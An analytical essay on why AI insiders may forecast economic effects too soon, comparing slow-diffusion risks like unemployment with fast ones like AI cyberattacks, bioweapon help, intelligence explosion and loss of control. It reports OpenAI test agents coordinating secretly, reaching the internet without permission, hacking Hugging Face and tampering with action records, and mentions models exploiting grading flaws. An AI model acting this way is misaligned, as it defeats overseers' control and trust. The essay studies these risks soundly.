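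Insiders also have information that outsiders can't get. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. While participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were making their final forecasts that October, some OpenAI staff could already use a model that would score 86.4% on MMLU, one of the benchmarks whose results later surprised the participants. But a seven-month head start helps much more with forecasting next year's benchmark scores than with forecasting the economy of 2040. It could even make a forecast of impact slightly worse, if an insider measures the lag between a model and its social effects from the day she first used the model instead of the day a hospital could buy it.

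### The rest of the job

Suppose that a job takes one day and that AI speeds up a share *p* of it by a factor of *s*. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p* of a day, and the rest now takes *p*/*s*. The speed-up for the whole job is the old time divided by the new time:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 40% of a one-day job four times as fast, the job takes 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of a day, so the worker can do 1.43 times as many jobs. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of computers with many processors. The table gives the overall speed-up for other values.

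| Share of the job AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.82 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.08 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

When AI speeds up only 40% of a job, making that part instant instead of four times as fast helps less than extending the fourfold speed-up to 60% of the job. Partial adoption shrinks the effect further. If a quarter of equal-sized firms do the whole job 1.43 times as fast and sell everything they produce, and the other firms change nothing, total output rises by about 11%. An engineer timing the task can therefore correctly find a fourfold gain while an economist correctly finds that national output rose by only about 11%.

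People in a lab know *s* well because they test it, but to know *p* they would have to know what other people do at work. Estimates of *p* can differ widely, as Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* shows. Language models could in theory help with 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but in practice Claude covers only 33% of them, TechInformed reports. If AI made those tasks four times as fast, the whole job would go 3.4 times as fast with the first figure and 1.3 times as fast with the second. The true share is probably above 33%, since people in these jobs also use other companies' models.

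Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call the tasks that limit output "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very fast while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed:

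GDP after ÷ GDP before = (1 / (1 − *c*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *c* is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Software is about 2% of American GDP. If *σ* is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, it would raise GDP by less than 1%. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Output rises by less than a fifth if *σ* is 0.3, rises by half if it is 0.5, and more than triples if it is 0.75.

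The result depends so heavily on *σ* that it is weak evidence by itself, and nobody has measured *σ* in an economy where AI does most office work. The calculation also assumes that the replaced office workers stay idle. If they moved to jobs that machines can't do, the gain would be larger.

The historical version of the argument is more persuasive. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's observation that an ordinary desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same half-century, American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Someone in 1970 who had perfectly forecast the improvement in computers would have been tempted to forecast an economic boom too, wrongly.

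Jones and Tonetti don't rule out a boom this time. In their model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously economists take weak links. But *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, largely because its author thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones does, which is partly a disagreement about capabilities.

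Unlike a lack of feedback, bottlenecks explain why forecasts of impact would tend to be too early. They explain less well why insiders would do worse than anyone else. Amodei listed several bottlenecks in 2024, and economists have written about them for decades, but knowing about them didn't help the economists in METR's trial.

### A company full of agents

Insiders may underestimate the lag because their own workplaces have hardly any. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that AI was radically changing software development at the company. But most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no effect on their firms' productivity over three years.

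The changes at Anthropic have since gone much further. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents first worked more hours than employees in March 2026, and worked six times as many in August. In research, agents worked 19 times as many hours as employees, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Engineers each submitted about five times as many changes to the company's code as in December 2025. Sales staff closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts per person.

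More agents don't necessarily produce more useful work, because people have to tell them what to do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. By the formula above, even a model that worked instantly would make a session only 1.25 times as fast. That understates the benefit of faster models, since one employee can run several sessions at once. But employees then have to divide their attention, and the share of sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, though part of this came from the company's growth.

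People in engineering and research could not read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week's output from their own agents: 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Agents are also bad at judging which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who are as upset about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. Hochstein points out that the study did not examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

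Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere. To check whether agents caused the rise in output, they compared 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who hadn't, and followed the same people over time. Output rose after adoption, and people deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human code. But engineers chose when to start, so someone who adopted agents just before a large project would seem to have become more productive because of them.

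Anthropic differs from most firms in ways that probably matter. Almost all its staff's work happens on a computer, and the people who make the model can ask a colleague when it goes wrong. Because the company is growing quickly, it can find new work for people whose tasks disappear. One team switched from writing short texts for the website to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. A shrinking insurer would have fewer places to move people.

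There is some evidence that other companies are changing in the same direction. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and they often got the most value from AI by reorganising jobs around it. Similarly, junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires at Anthropic to 9%. But the companies in the study had chosen to buy Claude, and firms that tried AI and gave up would be less likely to be included.

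Even a good early sign of a change doesn't show when the change will come. A visitor to one of the first American factories with a motor on each machine could have learned a lot about the factories of the 1920s, but not how long owners would take to build them.

### Money, warnings and who joins

Labs sell shares to investors who hope for future profits, so lab leaders benefit when people expect AI to change the economy soon. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. Employees often own shares too. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a company valuation of $500 billion.

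If money were the main cause of insiders' errors, their capability forecasts would also be too bold, since investors care about better models. The record of those forecasts is mixed so far. OpenAI met its target for a research intern, by its own measurements, and Amodei's forecast of powerful AI may turn out to be only somewhat too early. Money also gives companies reasons to play down some effects. A forecast of mass unemployment may impress investors, but it alarms voters. Altman's 2024 prediction that AGI would change jobs less than people thought better suited a company that wanted to avoid regulation.

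Some insiders and many close observers want to persuade governments to act before AI becomes dangerous. A person who gives a 20% chance of upheaval by 2028 may sensibly talk mostly about 2028, because a warning that arrives in 2029 would be useless. Listeners can easily mistake this for a prediction that upheaval will come by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo's case suggests that such warnings are often sincere. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. That is good evidence that he believed his forecasts, but not that they were accurate.

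Labs also attract people who already expect AI to be important. Suppose one in ten qualified engineers thinks AI will transform the economy within five years, and these engineers are nine times as likely as the others to join a lab. Half the lab's recruits will then hold this view before they learn anything from the inside. To find out how much selection matters, someone could ask recruits for their forecasts before they start and again a year later. Kokotajlo's dates don't separate selection from the effect of working at a lab, because his median reached 2027 in the same year he joined OpenAI.

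Selection could also make insiders' capability forecasts look more skilful than they are. If labs attract enthusiasts in every generation, insiders will seem skilful only when progress is fast. Herbert Simon was probably as enthusiastic in 1965 as Shane Legg was in 2011. General optimism could also explain the apparent skill of the experts in the 2022 tournament, who were optimistic about climate technology too.

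### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) gives a reason to expect caution rather than hype from people close to a technology. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built and tested these systems knew how much judgement lay behind the official accuracy figures. People who relied on the missiles without building them had fewer doubts than the engineers, and also fewer than outsiders, who included supporters of rival weapons. MacKenzie calls this pattern a trough because, on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the people with the fewest doubts are in a dip between the other two groups.

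Nuclear power in the 1950s fits MacKenzie's idea well, because Guy Suits, whose company would have to build reactors, was more doubtful about its cost than the financier Lewis Strauss. In AI, one would expect researchers who see models fail every day to give wider ranges than chief executives, investors or enthusiastic customers. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, told Patel that AGI was about ten years away, much later than the heads of the big labs were predicting. Many forecasters would now call that too slow, but MacKenzie's idea concerns how sure people are rather than how accurate they are.

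The trough may also explain overconfidence about social impact, because a person can be close to the technology but at some distance from the places where it is used. An AI researcher builds models but knows about hospitals only secondhand. Hinton knew neural networks, and Obermeyer and Emanuel knew medicine, but none of the three was a radiologist. Langlotz, who knew both AI and radiology, made the better forecast. These examples fit the idea, but such examples are easy to find once the outcome is known.

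### Were the capability forecasts really right?

All these explanations assume that insiders and close observers understood what AI could do, but they may have understood only its test scores. OpenAI announced o3's high score on SWE-bench Verified a few weeks before METR's first trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In January 2026, Peter McCrory told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most on the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable.

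We can tell a missing ability from a slow institution by seeing what happens when the model improves. If the institution is the obstacle, a better model should make little difference at first. In METR's first trial, programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, but in its second, ten of the same people seemed to work faster with newer tools. They had also had more practice, but such a quick change suggests that the earlier tools lacked some necessary ability. High benchmark scores had therefore made the capability forecasts of early 2025 look better than they were.

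Institutions and habits better explain other cases, such as the slow uptake of software for diabetic eye disease and ChatGPT users' neglect of its reasoning models. Patel's objection seems right for programming but wrong for eye clinics, so how much it weakens the claim about insiders depends on which forecasts we count.

Alternatively, there may be little to explain. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs runs until 2030, and if unemployment rises sharply before then, a supposed example of insider bias will turn out to be a successful forecast. Few forecasts have expired, and several of the misses came from makers of driverless cars, whose main mistake was about the technology. That leaves Hinton's advice about radiologists, Altman's remark about companies' output and perhaps Amodei's forecast about code. Those three misses would be weak evidence for a theory about how working in a lab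 affects people.

### Why did customers pay sooner than expected?

The low forecasts of AI companies' revenue in 2025 are awkward for several of these explanations, because they missed in the wrong direction.

| Explanation | What one would expect of revenue forecasts | Fit with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little feedback | Errors in either direction, but smaller at companies that see their own sales | Good for OpenAI, poor for Anthropic |
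| Bottlenecks | Nothing in particular, because customers pay before they reorganise | Not a test |
| Unusual workplace | Too high, because staff expect others to adopt AI as they did | Poor |
| Fundraising | Too high, because companies want to impress investors | Poor |
| Selection of enthusiasts | Too high | Poor |
| Benchmarks overstate ability | Too high, because disappointed customers stop paying | Poor |

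None of these results is decisive. A company may give investors a modest forecast to make it easier to beat, and the AI Digest respondents started from an outdated number. The workplace explanation could also be true in a narrower form. Many of the heaviest users of AI are programmers, whose work resembles that of lab staff, so what insiders see at work could help them predict how these customers will use AI but mislead them about everyone else. But if insiders exaggerated everything about AI, they would probably have exaggerated their sales as well.

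Bottlenecks fit the revenue figures better than they appear to in the table. A firm's AI bill depends on how much AI it uses, but its output depends on how fast it gets the whole job done. If a firm doubles its AI use to speed up 40% of its work eightfold instead of fourfold, its bill may double, but the work as a whole goes from 1.43 to only 1.54 times its original speed.

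## Which AI risks can arrive before AI has spread through society?

Even if insiders expect social change too soon, some of the risks they warn of can follow a new AI capability with hardly any lag, because they don't depend on widespread adoption. A hospital has to adopt AI before AI can replace its staff, but a criminal can use AI to break into the computers of a hospital that has never bought any.

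| Risk | Who has to use AI first | Diffusion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Most employers in several large industries | A great deal |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Governments, firms and the public, for most important decisions | A great deal |
| Cyberattacks | A few attackers | Little |
| Help with biological weapons | One small group | Little |
| AI research that runs without people | One lab | Almost none |
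| Loss of control over a lab's internal system | One lab | Almost none |

AI can cause mass unemployment only after every step between a new capability and its effect on jobs. Gradual loss of human influence takes at least as long. In this scenario, people hand more and more decisions to AI because it decides faster or better, until banks, courts and ministries can't function without it and few people remember how to do the work. This happens without anyone seizing power. Most businesses that use AI haven't changed anything else to use it, so they could still give it up fairly easily.

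The risks lower in the table can do great damage without wide AI adoption because the harm spreads by other means. For example, billions of computers already run software with undiscovered flaws, so an attacker with a better way of finding those flaws can exploit them even if the computers' owners never adopt AI.

A virus also spreads by itself. An AI model could help people with little training make a biological weapon by answering their questions and correcting mistakes that would otherwise have stopped them. They would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, but only one group has to succeed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time.

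A lab can also lose control of a system that only its own staff use, and this happened on a small scale in 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. More capable agents might keep running on computers outside the lab, where its staff couldn't easily switch them off.

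Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, but their views on safety don't depend on that expectation. They explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about jobs is separate from their argument about misuse. A reader can therefore accept that office work will change over decades and still worry about AI being used in cyberattacks next year.

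### Breaking into networks

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one in every completed run.

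AISI calls this network Zero Energy. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it with a security firm. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours at a median cost of $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", so AISI had underestimated progress even on a test it built.

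GPT-6.2 Astra could already break into a well-protected network when AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI had not yet released the model, so no member of the public had started using it.

In some ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A criminal would also have to get hold of such a model without its safeguards, perhaps by waiting for someone to publish an equally capable one. That wait would also delay the risk, but it can end without any firm reorganising its work.

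Anthropic had used the same reasoning to restrict Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on 7 April, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software and said it had no plans for a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic warned that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would probably improve substantially within months.

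The announcement was also good publicity. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

### An intelligence explosion inside one company

In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would lead to an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop in how labs now use AI, while others see only people working with better tools.

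Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less, and that this "intelligence explosion" may be near. Chan's coauthors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for a lab he might want to promote. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made much the same argument 18 months earlier.

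A lab could start the process without selling anything. Each model does more of the research than the last, and the lab can immediately use the resulting better model for research. Anthropic reports that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. If an AI system needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, those computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

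More researchers wouldn't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the quality of the software. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the result is:

growth rate of software quality = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Here *A* is the quality of the software, *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *c* is a constant. If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If *λ* is smaller, progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

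Averaging earlier estimates for three areas of AI research gives 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. Better software currently halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. With those averages, each further doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now. But if *λ* were 0.8 and *β* were 1, the same nine doublings would take more than six years. For two of the three areas, the range of uncertainty includes values at which progress slows. The averages may also be too high, because labs' computing power grew rapidly during the same period and may have caused some of the progress.

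The usual objection to an intelligence explosion is that too little computing power would prevent it, because researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four labs from 2014 to 2024 to estimate *σ*, which here measures how easily extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computers. Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of elasticity for the whole economy. The estimate is about 2.6 in one version of the model and about zero in another, which assumes that useful experiments must get bigger as the best models do.

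Suppose a lab gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computers, and the two inputs have equal weight in the formula. If *σ* is 2, its research output rises about thirtyfold. If *σ* is 0.5, its output doesn't quite double, and even a million times as many researchers would add almost nothing more. Whitfill and Wu couldn't tell which version was right. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

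Labs may also need data from outside. A model can practise mathematics and programming on problems that a computer marks in seconds, but Chan and colleagues expect progress in subjects such as biology to depend more on slow, expensive feedback from the real world. AI might therefore take over AI research before it has learned much about how a hospital works. Training a model also takes time, sometimes three months or more.

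Labs buy chips with money from investors and customers, so AI has to spread somewhat for the labs to keep growing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this link in a model where higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors led to a "singularity", in which growth becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result is better evidence that growth could accelerate than of where it would end. The simulation assumes little automation outside software, and in 2025 AI companies' customers paid sooner than either the companies or close observers had expected.

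The objection that seems hardest to answer is that, even after an intelligence explosion, an AI system better than people at every task on a computer still couldn't build a factory or run a drug trial alone. Chan and colleagues accept that such a system might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulations take time. Power also depends on access to money, machines and people who follow instructions, and someone usually has to grant that access.

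AI can sometimes get access without anyone granting it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But governing a country takes much more than breaking into a company's servers, and an AI system still depends on people as long as they run its power stations. Automated AI research needs almost no diffusion, while a takeover probably needs some, though perhaps much less than mass unemployment does.

In *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), published in May, Jack Clark didn't expect AI research to be fully automated in 2026, but thought a model might train its successor without human help within a year or two, at least at a level below the best models. He sensibly separated this forecast about research from what would follow, which he called a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

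### Two risk dates from one capability date

Suppose an insider predicts that by the start of 2028 AI will be able to do almost any office job and to escape a lab's control. The insider expects the danger of an escape to begin at once and mass unemployment to follow a year later. A listener accepts the 2028 date but thinks insiders are bad at judging how long effects take to follow capabilities, so the listener assumes a lag of zero to one year for the escape and five to fifteen years for unemployment. All these numbers are illustrative.

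| Risk | Insider's date | Listener's lag | Listener's date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape of an internal system becomes possible | 2028 | 0–1 year | 2028–2029 | 0–1 year later |
| Mass unemployment | 2029 | 5–15 years | 2033–2043 | 4–14 years later |

If the listener discounts the insider's social forecasts, the date for unemployment moves by up to 14 years and the date for the escape by at most one. If the capability arrived three years late, in 2031, both dates would move by three years, and an escape would become possible in 2031 or 2032. The timing of a risk that needs little diffusion depends almost entirely on when the capability arrives, so a listener who trusts insiders on capability has little reason to push back the date of such a risk.

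The example gives both risks the same capability date, which is unrealistic. Models could already break into a simulated company network in 2026, whereas AI that can do almost any office job may be years away. Using separate dates would further widen the gap between a major AI-assisted cyberattack and mass unemployment. The dates for an escape are also only the earliest one could happen, and a lab with good monitoring might run dangerous systems for decades without losing control of one.

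### Slow adoption delays defences too

Slow institutions protect workers from sudden unemployment but leave people exposed to attacks for longer. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found, by its own estimate, 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had told the maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75.

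Part of the delay was normal, because maintainers usually have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. Anthropic also probably didn't know about some fixes. But fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. People also have to confirm that a flaw is real before they fix it, and every user has to install the new version afterwards. Finding flaws used to be the bottleneck in software security, but now that AI can do that, the bottleneck is these human steps.

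Some defenders moved faster, including companies using an Anthropic security tool, which fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to coordinate with volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of its Firefox browser. But these are well-staffed software organisations, and a small water company or rural hospital may not even have a list of the software it runs.

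*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes an "adaptation buffer". This is the period between when the best models gain a dangerous ability and when models with that ability become widely available. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner doesn't think governments can make the buffer last forever. The first model with a given ability may need an enormous data centre, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, and within a couple of years a model with the same ability may run on a good gaming computer. Stopping people from using it would then require ever more intrusive surveillance. The Knight First Amendment Institute page similarly argues for spreading defences across society instead of relying on one chokepoint.

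Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. With that lag, a hospital that needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable systems would be exposed for 14 months. The lag for a particular ability could be longer or shorter than average. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, only nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, but with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

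Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of the most dangerous models for a while and by forecasting their abilities earlier. Insiders could help a lot with the forecasting even if they know nothing about labour markets. For example, an accurate warning in January that models will be able to attack hardened networks by November would give defenders ten extra months to prepare.

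Adaptation buffers won't help much against loss of control, because if the first dangerous system escapes from the lab that built it, there is no period in which only careful people have it. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, and she doubts that relying on these buffers would be enough even against misuse if several threats arrived within a few years.

Laws also take time to take effect. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, The Next Web reported that month. According to The National Law Review, an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, so the longer delay mainly affects harms that come from widespread use. But Chan and colleagues think that today's reporting rules don't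 adequately cover AI that companies use only for their own research, where some of the fastest risks would begin.

By 4 December, three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress or in draft, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator that could block dangerous models, but most measures in one, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. In the worked example, that is at least four years before mass unemployment but six months after an escape becomes possible. The new regulator would then still have to hire people who understand the models.

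Governments can move faster when only a few companies have to change. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Hiring an auditor is much easier than proving that a model is safe, but the order shows that rules for a handful of labs don't have to spread far to take effect. Retraining office workers would be slower because thousands of colleges and employers would have to act. If unemployment from AI took ten years to arrive, they would have time, provided they started before they were sure it was coming.

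### Are estimates of catastrophe also social forecasts?

In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction from AI above 10% within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Two months later Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

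Neither man has a record of forecasting such events, since there haven't been any. Their intuitions about extinction deserve little trust by Kahneman and Klein's test, because nobody can practice forecasting it and get feedback. The same is true of the intuitions of people who think the risk is negligible.

The 2022 tournament is the only large test of whether people who are better at shorter-term forecasts are more or less worried about AI. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants who had done best on the questions resolved so far were not clearly more or less worried than the rest, and none of the correlations the Forecasting Research Institute calculated was statistically significant.

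That result doesn't mean the two sides are equally likely to be right. Few of the resolved questions were about AI, and skill at predicting that little will change is poor preparation for judging an unprecedented event. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of long-term risk, but the next large group of questions won't resolve until 2030, after Christiano's three years have passed.

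Estimates of catastrophe mix technical and social judgements, and it helps to separate them. Roughly:

risk = P(dangerous capability) × P(control fails, given the capability) × P(catastrophe, given that control fails)

An insider might give these three conditions probabilities of 80%, 30% and 50%, for a total risk of 12%. The first is a capability forecast. The second depends partly on how training shapes a model's behaviour, which is a technical question, and partly on how carefully a lab checks its own systems, which staff can see for themselves. The third is mostly a social forecast, because it depends on whether an AI system could gain enough power before governments, companies and other AI systems stopped it.

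A listener who halves only the third probability gets a total chance of catastrophe of 6%, which would still justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. The listener might reasonably cut the estimate further, because people who already fear AI are more likely to choose careers in AI safety. Money seems less likely to be the main motive, since most companies don't benefit when their staff say the product might kill everyone.

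The third probability might also be too low. Insiders who expect change too soon may exaggerate how quickly an AI system could gain power, but they may also exaggerate how quickly people could respond, and correcting that second mistake would raise the estimate. Someone who assumes that every important computer network would install a fix within days is making the same kind of mistake as someone who expects law firms to reorganise within a year.
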